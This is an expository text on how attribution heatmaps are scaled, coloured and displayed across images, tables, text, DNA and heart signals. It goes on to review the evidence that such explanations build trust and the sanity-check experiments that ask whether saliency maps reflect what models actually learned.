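Each pixel has one colour in the heatmap, so software first merges its three scores. Captum, an attribution library from Meta, adds them, whereas Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. If a pixel's scores are +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, the sum is 0 and the pixel stays blank, but the largest absolute value is 0.5, which could make the pixel one of the brightest in the picture.

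Captum then shows absolute values unless the user asks for something else. As in the loan example, this hides which features lowered the score.

Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from plain gradients by dropping the sign and using absolute values. They explain that the sign in photographs depends more on lighting and colouring than on the object. For example, a white ball on a dark background has a positive gradient, while a dark ball on a bright background has a negative one. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset.

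Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, are more wary of removing signs, because the maps of two very different networks can then look alike. They found that most negative pixels lie across an edge from positive ones and only add clutter, but occasionally a whole object counts against the predicted class. They recommend showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative pixels only if they prove redundant.

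### Scaling, clipping and colour

The next step is to choose which score gets the strongest colour. Software often uses the largest score in the map and divides every score by it. The table shows the results for two maps with three regions each.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Map B | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 0 |
| Either map after division | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

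The two pictures are identical. If the scores add up to a change in probability, the regions in map A raised the probability by 99 percentage points and those in map B by about 1. Captum warns the user only if the number it divides by is below 0.00001, so it wouldn't warn about map B. Captum's colour bar, which is off by default, wouldn't distinguish the maps either, because it shows the scaled values and would run from 0 to 1 for both.

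A shared scale avoids this. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, divided all their scores by 0.405, the largest in their dataset, so a given shade represented the same score in every sentence. But weak maps almost disappear on a shared scale. On a scale set by map A, the strongest region of map B would have 1% of the full colour.

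Even within one map, a few extreme scores can hide the rest. Sundararajan and colleagues computed integrated gradients for a photograph of a fireboat and drew them without correction. The picture showed little more than the 500 highest-scoring pixels out of about a million, and these held only 7.7% of the total attribution. Showing 75% of the total would require including pixels with 1/25 of the largest score. If the pixel with the largest score has a brightness of 255, those pixels have a brightness of about 10, which looks black.

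The usual remedy is clipping, which gives the full colour to every score above some limit. When Sundararajan and colleagues set the limit at the 99th percentile, the ratio fell from 25 to 5, and the fainter pixels became visible, with a brightness of about 50. However, the top 1% of pixels then all look the same.

The picture also depends on how the software sets the upper limit of the colour scale. Suppose one pixel in a map has a score of 100 and the other 999 have a score of 1. If the limit is the 99th percentile, it equals 1, and all 1,000 pixels get the full colour. Captum instead clips the highest scores that together make up 2% of the total attribution. The large pixel holds about 9% of the total, so the scale still runs up to 100 and the picture shows a single dot on an almost blank background.

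Colours have no fixed meaning either. Captum uses green for positive scores and red for negative ones, two colours that many colour-blind readers can't tell apart. The SHAP software uses red for features that raise the score and blue for those that lower it, the reverse of the earlier loan table. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks evidence for the class in some panels and blue marks it in others. Grad-CAM maps often use a rainbow scale, which can make a gradual rise in the scores look like separate zones.

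### Resolution and smoothing

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes enlarging Grad-CAM's coarse grid to fit the image as a separate step for display. Many networks end with a 7×7 grid. When this grid is stretched over a 224×224 image, each cell covers 32×32 pixels, so the colours of all 50,176 pixels come from just 49 values.

The simplest way is to fill each patch with one colour, which gives a visible mosaic. Most software instead uses bilinear interpolation, which blends the scores of neighbouring cells. Suppose two neighbouring cells have scores of 1 and 0.2, and their centres are 32 pixels apart. The interpolated score falls by 0.025 per pixel and reaches 0.5 after 20 pixels, where a reader might see the edge of the highlighted region. In the mosaic, the edge between the cells is 16 pixels from the first centre. The model supplied only the two scores, and the smooth curve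 around an animal's head comes from the interpolation.

*Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same Grad-CAM map of a bald eagle both ways, and the mosaic looks noisier and more distorted. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) calls the effect of the usual procedure "implicit smoothing". The patches can also mislead because each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so a cell in the last layer depends on much more of the image than the 32×32 pixels beneath it.

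Designers also smooth pixel-level maps on purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues fill small holes in the highlighted areas, remove stray specks and can then outline the regions with the most attribution. This makes a map easier to read, but they concede that a model may rely on a fine texture that looks like noise. Smilkov and colleagues likewise say that nobody can tell in advance whether the specks in a gradient map are an artefact or reflect how the network classifies the image.

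### Placing the map on the image

A heatmap alone doesn't show which object lies under a bright patch, so software usually combines it with the image. One of Captum's options lays the heatmap at 50% opacity over a grey copy of the photograph. This makes it easy to match bright patches to objects but hides the original colours and some of the detail. A doctor may need that detail to check the diagnosis, so Sundararajan and colleagues suggest outlines or a button that switches the heatmap off.

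Another option multiplies each pixel of the photograph by its scaled score, so that unimportant areas go dark. This mixes the score with the pixel's brightness, so a pixel with a brightness of 200 and a score of 0.1 ends up at 20, the same as a pixel with a brightness of 20 and a score of 1. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for methods that multiply gradients by pixel values. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, even if the model relied on it. Multiplication can also copy a sharp edge from the photograph into a map that had none.

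### Tables

A table has few enough features for a display to label each one. The SHAP heatmap shows many cases at once, with cases along one axis and features along the other. The example below uses the earlier loan formula, where the average applicant scores 6.

| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Applicant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −3 | +3 | 0 | −6 |
| Income | +2 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
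| Years employed | +2 | −2 | 0 | +3 |
| Score | 7 | 5 | 10 | 3 |

The software replaces the numbers with colours, draws the scores as a curve above the grid and puts cases with similar attributions next to each other. Bars at the side show each feature's average absolute attribution, which here is 3 for debt, 2 for income and 1.75 for years employed. With thousands of cases, each column is a thin stripe, so a reader can see groups of applicants but not individuals.

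All the cases share one colour scale, so debt is shaded at only half strength for applicant 1, although it would be the darkest cell if that applicant were pictured alone. The colours show the features' contributions, not their values. Applicant 2 gets +3 for having no debt, so a reader who took a strong colour to mean a large debt would conclude the opposite of the truth.

A waterfall plot shows a single case with bars instead of colors. For applicant 1, it starts at the average of 6, rises to 8 with years employed and to 10 with income, then falls to 7 with debt. A force plot puts the same bars on one line, with those that raise the score on one side and those that lower it on the other. Both plots usually print each feature's value beside its bar. A ratio of 3 to 2 is also much easier to see in the lengths of two bars than in two shades of red.

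### Words and tokens

The usual display for text puts a coloured background behind each word. Captum darkens the background as scores move away from zero, but a score of +1 lowers its lightness from 100% to 50%, while a score of −1 lowers it only to 60%. Evidence against the prediction therefore looks weaker than equally strong evidence for it. Captum's text display also doesn't rescale the scores, so a word with a score of 0.009 gets a white background, whereas an image whose largest score is 0.009 gets the full range of colour.

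A language model's tokens can be smaller than words. If a model splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", a heatmap can colour the two pieces separately or add their scores and colour the whole word. If the scores are +2 and −2, the separate pieces would have opposite colours, but the whole word would have no colour because its total is zero.

A classifier makes one prediction per text, but a language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes. A 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt therefore has 200 heatmaps and 200,000 scores for the prompt alone. A tool can show them as a grid of prompt tokens against answer tokens, or colour the prompt for whichever answer token the user selects. It can also explain the answer as a whole, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens:

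log P(answer) = Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

Adding up the scores in the same way gives a single map of the prompt. That map doesn't show which part of the answer each word affected, and a word that made one token more likely and another less likely may appear to have had no effect.

In the formula, the earlier answer tokens are also inputs. Once a model has written "Par", the next piece, "is", may depend more on "Par" than on anything in the question. A heatmap that colours only the prompt omits this influence. The omission is larger for models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, since the final answer may depend mainly on that reasoning.

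### DNA

Models of DNA predict properties such as how strongly a protein will bind to a given stretch. One common display shows the sequence with each letter scaled by its attribution. Important letters are tall, and letters with negative scores hang below the line.

Another display shows every possible single mutation. The software replaces each letter in turn with each of the other three and records how the prediction changes. A stretch of 200 letters needs 600 altered copies. The result is a grid with four rows, one for each letter. For the sequence GATA, with made-up numbers, it might look like this:

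| New letter | Position 1 (G) | Position 2 (A) | Position 3 (T) | Position 4 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | – | −4 | – |
| C | −3 | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| G | – | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| T | −3 | −3 | – | 0 |

A dash marks the original letter at that position. If the display scales each letter by the average drop in the prediction across the three changes, the heights are 3, 2, 4 and 0. The final A disappears, even though one change there raises the prediction by 2 and another lowers it by 2. The grid shows both effects but is harder to read. Both displays can miss a pattern that occurs twice if one copy is enough for the model's prediction, just as occlusion can miss a car's wheels.

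### Heart traces and other signals

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity over time, usually from 12 angles called leads. A ten-second recording with 500 measurements a second per lead has 60,000 values, each with its own score. Captum can draw coloured bands behind each lead's curve, colour the curve itself, or put all the leads in one panel. The last option adds the scores across leads, so a moment that counts for the prediction in one lead and against it in another can lose its colour.

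A single measurement covers two thousandths of a second and means little by itself, so doctors look at the shape of a heartbeat or the time between beats. Colour can mark two neighbouring peaks, but it can't show whether the model used their height or the gap between them.

### What a reader can check by looking

Almost anyone can see whether a highlighted part of a photograph contains a dog, but not whether the model used the dog's shape, its fur or the grass between its legs. A highlighted blood value is harder to interpret. A doctor may know that a potassium level is high, but cannot tell from the number alone whether it should count towards the patient's diagnosis.

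In DNA, GATA looks like any other four letters, so a biologist has to compare it with known binding patterns or change it in a laboratory experiment to find out whether it matters. A heart trace is easier to read than DNA but harder than text, since a cardiologist can recognise an abnormal beat that most people would miss. Text is easy to read, but readers have their own opinions about which words should matter, and these can affect how they interpret the colours.

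### Experiments that changed the display

Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to compare displays of the same attributions for a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Two of the doctors judged each image. Over 87 images, they preferred the unclipped map to the clipped one by about two to one. The unclipped maps missed important signs of disease more often but highlighted irrelevant areas less often. On 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines to the clipped maps, again by about two to one, although the outlines missed more signs of disease.

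The experiment measured doctors' preferences, not how accurately they diagnosed, and a display they dislike may still be useful for checking the model. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the image that is unrelated to the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate certain cameras with certain diagnoses.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps. Each person saw the maps as heatmaps, as contour lines or as masks that showed or hid each pixel. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map with different settings and picked those that matched the object in the photograph. The type of display made no significant difference overall, but it mattered more as the map fitted the object better. For one map of a polar bear, one participant accepted six of the nine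 heatmaps, while another accepted three of the nine masks. The mask cut the bear in two, whereas the heatmap showed a dimmer area joining the halves.

People also accepted more versions of a map that covered too much (3.6 on average) than versions that covered too little (2.4). A blurry map that extends beyond the object may therefore seem better than a tighter one. But people were judging how plausible the maps looked, which may not predict how well they work with a model. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that factors related to the explanation itself had "surprisingly little impact" on performance.

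*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read the colours in text heatmaps correctly. Fifty people each saw 150 short English reviews with words in shades of red, and rated how important one of the words was to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours came from random scores, so they had no connection with a word's length or meaning. If people had gone by the colours alone, neither would have affected their ratings.

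Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ones, which suggests that people partly rated how important the word seemed to them. Ratings also drifted upwards during the experiment. A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the upward drift and the effects of word length and sentence length.

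In a third study, 60 people saw real integrated-gradients scores in three displays: ordinary highlights, highlights with corrected colours, and bars above the words. The correction used the first study's results to lighten words that people were likely to overrate and darken those they were likely to underrate. It removed the drift but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. The bars removed the effect of word length, as one would expect, since all the bars have the same width. Neither display removed most of the other distortions.

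Jacovi and colleagues found the word-length effect again in a study of 150 Wikipedia sentences with 100 participants, and showed that the colour of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With real SHAP scores, neighbours still affected the ratings, but in a different pattern, so a designer can't rely on one fixed correction for every kind of score.

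## Why were heatmaps expected to build trust?

Researchers have claimed that heatmaps make people more willing to accept a model's predictions. They have also claimed that heatmaps help people tell a good model from a bad one, or a right prediction from a wrong one. From 2016 onwards, papers often made both claims together. The claims conflict when the model is bad, because a heatmap should raise trust under the first claim and lower it under the second.

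### Explaining single decisions before 2016

Early work on explaining single decisions had other aims. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) noted that most methods for finding important features described a whole dataset at once, and that only decision trees explained individual cases. They proposed explaining individual cases with the gradient of the predicted probability, which works for many other kinds of model.

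Their main application was drug discovery. Chemists often modify a promising compound to improve it, and an explanation could help them choose what to change. Baehrens and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA, then computed explanations for 4,512 others. They described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Chemists already knew that ten of these tend to cause mutations and that five others counteract them. In the explanations, nine of the ten raised the predicted risk and all five others lowered it. The exception was a substructure found in very few compounds in the data.

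Baehrens and colleagues found this agreement reassuring, but pointed out that such a "sanity check" is possible only where the right answer is already known. For example, substructures called epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but chemists had known since 1983 that they don't have this effect in steroids. The model had learned this exception, and its explanations gave epoxides almost no weight in steroids. A chemist who knew only the general rule could have mistaken this for a fault. The model also seemed to give less weight in steroids to a second harmful substructure, and Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier report of that. The explanations couldn't show whether this was a discovery or an error, because they reflect what the model has learned even when it is wrong.

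Bach and colleagues came closer to an argument about trust in 2015, when they presented heatmaps as a way for a human expert to verify a classifier's decisions. They expected a poor classifier to produce less informative heatmaps. Their examples were two photographs of toilet paper for which the network gave the correct class a low score and the heatmaps were unconvincing. If poor classifiers generally produced less informative heatmaps, people could judge a model by how its heatmaps look. But two photographs are very little evidence, and Bach and colleagues admitted that it was unclear how to evaluate a heatmap beyond looking at it.

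Verifying a decision also takes more than checking that the bright pixels lie on the object. In one of their heatmaps, some of the evidence for "tabby cat" came from the road under the cat, which resembled its fur in colour and texture. That looks like a mistake, but they also note that a network can use context, such as bottles as evidence for a dining table. An expert who sees a bright patch beside the object has to decide whether the network made a mistake or used relevant context.

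### The argument behind LIME

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues made trust the main reason for explaining predictions. They began by observing that people won't use a model they don't trust. They also distinguished between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use.

Their example is a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The argument has three steps:

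1. The explanation shows the doctor which features the model relied on.
2. The doctor knows from experience which features should matter.
3. The doctor accepts the prediction if the two agree and rejects it if they don't.

To judge a whole model, a person would repeat this for a small, varied set of predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this was necessary because accuracy on test data can be misleading. They cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that used the number would do well on test data from the same source but could fail on new patients. An explanation with "patient ID" at the top would reveal the problem.

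Ribeiro and colleagues argued that explanations help people tell good models from bad ones if the explanations are faithful and intelligible. They also argued that explanations increase acceptance, citing earlier findings that people were more willing to accept film recommendations and other automated advice that came with explanations. Those findings don't show whether the advice deserved to be accepted.

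In one of the paper's examples, an explanation may justify trust in the classifier but not in its answer. The image classifier Inception gave a photograph of an acoustic guitar a 32% probability of showing an electric guitar and a 24% probability of showing an acoustic one. LIME's explanation for the wrong answer highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues write that this kind of explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" even when its top answer is wrong, because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. That may be a fair judgement of the classifier, since the two instruments have similar fretboards. But someone deciding whether to accept the answer "electric guitar" would be worse off trusting it more.

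An experiment can distinguish between the two claims if it includes both a good model and a bad one. It also needs to rule out a third possibility, that explanations make people warier of every model.

| If heatmaps... | Trust in a good model | Trust in a bad model |
|---|---|---|
| make people accept models | rises | rises |
| help people tell models apart | rises or stays high | falls |
| make people warier in general | falls | falls |

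### Choosing between two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their argument on classifiers trained to distinguish texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The training data came from online discussion groups. The word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism, so a classifier could score well by using the headers.

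They compared a classifier trained on the original data with one trained after they removed many of these misleading words by hand. To test both classifiers outside that data, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

| Classifier | Accuracy on discussion-group test data | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier had the higher test accuracy but did little better than guessing on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion, but no expertise in machine learning, to choose between the classifiers using explanations instead of accuracy. Each worker saw up to six documents, with up to six important words marked for each classifier, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world.

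The experiment had four versions with 100 workers each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. The documents were either picked at random or chosen by an algorithm for variety. Most workers chose the better classifier, and they did best with LIME and the varied documents.

This is good evidence that explanations can reveal a fault that test accuracy hides. It is less clear how much the explanations added, because every group saw some kind of explanation, with no comparison group that saw only the documents and predictions. The fault was also easy to recognise, since anyone can see that "Posting" and "Host" have nothing to do with religion. The workers only had to say which classifier was better. The cleaned one was still wrong on 31% of the web pages, and the experiment didn't test whether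 anyone could tell which pages those were.

In a second experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten workers each looked at ten explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately with each worker's deletions. Two more rounds with new workers produced 250 classifiers. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and accuracy improved on the web pages, even though the workers never saw them. This use of explanations doesn't depend on whether anyone's trust is justified, because the developer can measure the repaired classifier's accuracy on new data.

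Ribeiro and colleagues also ran tests with simulated users. In one, they labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy. The simulated user rejected a prediction if, according to the explanation, removing those features would change it. Decisions based on LIME were more accurate than those based on three alternatives. But the researchers assumed the second step of the argument by having the simulated user recognise every untrustworthy feature that appeared in an explanation, whereas a real doctor may not know whether a feature should matter.

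### Huskies and wolves

For their last experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. The classifier was right about eight of them and wrong about a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student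 had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations appeared to work as Ribeiro and colleagues had hoped. Most of the students who had trusted the classifier no longer did, and almost all the students could now name its fault. The drop in trust is also evidence against the idea that explanations make people accept any model, at least when the model's fault is this visible.

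The experiment can't show that explanations help people tell good classifiers from bad ones, because the students saw only a bad one. Seeing explanations might have made them more suspicious of a good classifier too. A second version with a classifier that used the animals' faces could have tested this.

The study also had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Snow matched the classifier's answer in all ten pictures, and 12 students had mentioned it the first time. More might have noticed it on a second look, especially since being asked the same questions again suggests that there is something to find. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that the sample was small. The students had an advantage over most users because they already knew that a classifier can learn a pattern that holds only in its training data.

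The fault was also one that LIME could reveal, because snow covers a separate part of a photograph. LIME couldn't have highlighted an overall tint such as sepia.

### The Grad-CAM experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues also wrote in 2016 that models must be able to explain their predictions if people are to trust them and make them part of everyday life. They said the purpose of explanations changes as AI improves. While AI is much weaker than people, explanations help researchers find its failures. Once it is about as good as people and reliable enough to use, explanations should establish "appropriate trust and confidence". When it is much stronger, as in chess or Go, explanations can teach people to make better decisions.

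In this scheme, building trust is the aim only for models that are already reliable. Accepting more of a reliable model's predictions is usually an improvement, so the two claims are easy to confuse, but they still differ for the predictions the model gets wrong.

In their first experiment with people, Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether a heatmap shows which class it is meant to explain. They took photographs containing two kinds of object, made a heatmap for one of them and asked 43 crowd workers which one it depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, so even Guided Grad-CAM was only about 11 points better than chance. Workers also identified the class more easily from DeconvNet maps than from guided backpropagation maps, although the researchers thought the latter looked nicer,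 so a heatmap's appeal is a poor guide to how well people can tell which class it explains.

A second experiment, with 54 workers, measured trust in two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16. Workers saw the predicted class and one map from each network, without being told which network produced which map, and rated which network seemed more reliable. A score of 0 meant the two seemed equally reliable, +1 meant VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable, and +2 meant it seemed clearly more reliable. The average score was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation.

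The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers couldn't choose the network with the right answer. They preferred the better network based on the heatmaps alone. But because they never saw a wrong prediction, the experiment doesn't show whether a heatmap would have helped them recognize one, which is what someone using a single model needs to know.

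Guided backpropagation also produced much of the effect, though its maps barely distinguish one class from another. The workers may have judged the networks by how sharp or tidy the maps looked. AlexNet and VGG-16 have different architectures, which can make their maps look different for reasons unrelated to accuracy. With only one pair of networks, we can't know whether the better network usually has the better-looking maps.

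Another of their tests shows that a convincing map can accompany a bad prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to see, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability of 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM's map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, which they present as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust. A user would normally see the map for "airliner", but the example shows that a map can mark the right object for a class to which the network gives almost no probability.

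Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find a gender bias in a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. As with the repaired text classifier, finding such a flaw helps a developer improve a model before anyone relies on it.

### SHAP and the DARPA programme

By 2017, researchers could mention the link between explanation and trust without defending it. Lundberg and Lee open their paper on SHAP by stating that the ability to interpret a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust", but they didn't test this. Their user studies tested plausibility by measuring how well different attributions agreed with human intuition.

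In May 2017, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a four-year programme on explainable AI. The agency wanted soldiers and intelligence analysts to be able to use systems whose reasoning they couldn't inspect. For example, an analyst might have to decide which of many recommendations to pursue from a system that often raises false alarms. According to Gunning's (2017) slides about the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the goal was for users who now ask "When can I trust you?" to be able to say "I know when to trust you".

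*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes 11 teams that developed explainable systems and another that studied the psychology of explanation. Heatmaps were one of many approaches, along with written explanations, causal models and examples from the training data. Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, who helped develop Grad-CAM, belonged to a team that used it to explain answers to questions about images.

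The programme's measure of trust was how well users could tell when to trust a system's recommendations and when not to. This is the second claim, and the planned experiments were better suited to testing it than the husky experiment was. They would compare people using the same system with full, partial or no explanations, and a control group using a conventional system. In the psychologists' model, an explanation could at first cause either trust or mistrust, before the user learned how far to rely on the system.

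Even so, Gunning and Aha repeat the first claim when they describe individual projects. They write that one team's explanations would help users understand a system, "engendering trust in automation", and that another team's interface might help people find flaws in a system's decisions and also "improve user trust". Finding flaws should normally reduce trust until someone has fixed them.

DARPA's Matt Turek presented some of the programme's results in July 2021. Turek reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations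 were more helpful when the AI was wrong.

The preference for explanations supports the first claim, and their greater value when the AI was wrong supports the second. But these findings combine many kinds of explanation, and Turek gives no effect sizes for them, so they don't show how much heatmaps contributed. In another result, on self-driving cars, letting users give the system advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The advice also made the cars safer, so there was some reason for the extra trust.

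## Does a heatmap show what the model used?

LIME's argument for trust starts from the claim that an explanation shows which features the model relied on. If the claim is false, a doctor who compares the explanation with medical knowledge learns nothing about the model. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a deep network, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly. They can damage the model and check whether the heatmap changes, delete the highlighted features and check whether the prediction changes, or build a task in which only one part of the input reveals the answer.

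Looking at a heatmap is a poor substitute for these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps from an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector has no access to the classifier, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A heatmap that traces the outline of a bird therefore seems to show that the network used the bird, even if it didn't.

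### Randomising the model

If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, it should change as random numbers replace the network's trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on a classifier called Inception v3. They randomised its weights in 17 steps, from the output end back to the input, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

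They measured the change with several similarity scores. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the pixels in each map by attribution and compares the two orders. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps patch by patch.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input were mixed. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values. For signed values, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

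Multiplying by the input explains the mixed result. The table shows the same four pixels, two of which are black, multiplied by two sets of made-up random slopes.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First random gradient | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| First gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Second random gradient | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
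| Second gradient × input | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

The two maps have opposite signs, but both are blank where the picture is black and strongest at its brightest pixel. Software that drops the signs would draw nearly identical heatmaps for them.

Convolution can also produce outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum at the end. The slope at a pixel depends on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the slope is constant there and changes only where the pattern does, as at an edge.

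A second test trains networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training data, but did no better than chance on new data. Heatmaps that explain how pictures relate to labels should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit. Integrated gradients and gradient × input maps changed sign but kept the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

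*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended the tests to text and more methods. On images, DeepLIFT and every method that leaves the gradients unmodified produced different heatmaps when the model's weights were randomized. But passing is only a minimum requirement, because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, a method can pass both original tests and still be uninformative.

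### Objections to the randomisation test

A faithful method can fail the test if the task is too simple. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there. A trained network should respond to it too, and two similar heatmaps would then both be right.

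Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the heatmap for a trained network should differ from the heatmap for an untrained one. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. The photograph that determined the label always came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and the other always came from a second group. They trained a network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso for this network but both photographs for a network with random weights, so guided backpropagation passed the test on this task.

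Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye. Their result may also be compatible with the earlier finding that guided backpropagation barely distinguished a cat from a dog. That network had learned to recognise both animals, whereas training on pairs favoured a network that ignored baboons. Guided backpropagation might show which objects a network responds to at all, but not which of them supports a particular class.

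Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring and to the order of the layers. Most of them had also helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does badly on the test, but their argument can be checked by calculation. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the factor is about 0.8. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0, which counts as the best possible result. The test therefore favours noisy maps, and plain gradient maps are noisy.

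Randomising from the output end also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper part of VGG-16 and used relevance propagation to explain its output for a photograph of a man holding a fish by a lake. The heatmap still marked the man's face and the fish's outline and left the water blank. A faithful method should do this if the lower layers hardly respond to smooth water, because the later layers can't use information that never reaches them.

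Strong signals also tend to stay strong when weights are randomised. If one of a neuron's two inputs is five times as large as the other and the neuron gets new random weights, the smaller input contributes more in only about 6% of the cases where the larger input's contribution is positive. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, its class scores remained correlated with the original ones, so a heatmap that changed completely would have exaggerated the change in the model.

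Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with one that puts blurred patches over the parts of the image a heatmap highlights. On three networks, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did worse than the gradient methods on the randomisation test but clearly better on the patch test. Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should change when the network's weights are randomised, but they recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the heatmap changes at all, not to rank methods.

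### Revised tests and recent results

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. Smooth MPRT (for model parameter randomisation test) averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises the layers from the input end. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and avoids similarity scores. It measures how disordered each map is, using the entropy of a histogram of its attributions, and calculates

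(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. A higher result is better because a network with random weights should produce a less orderly map.

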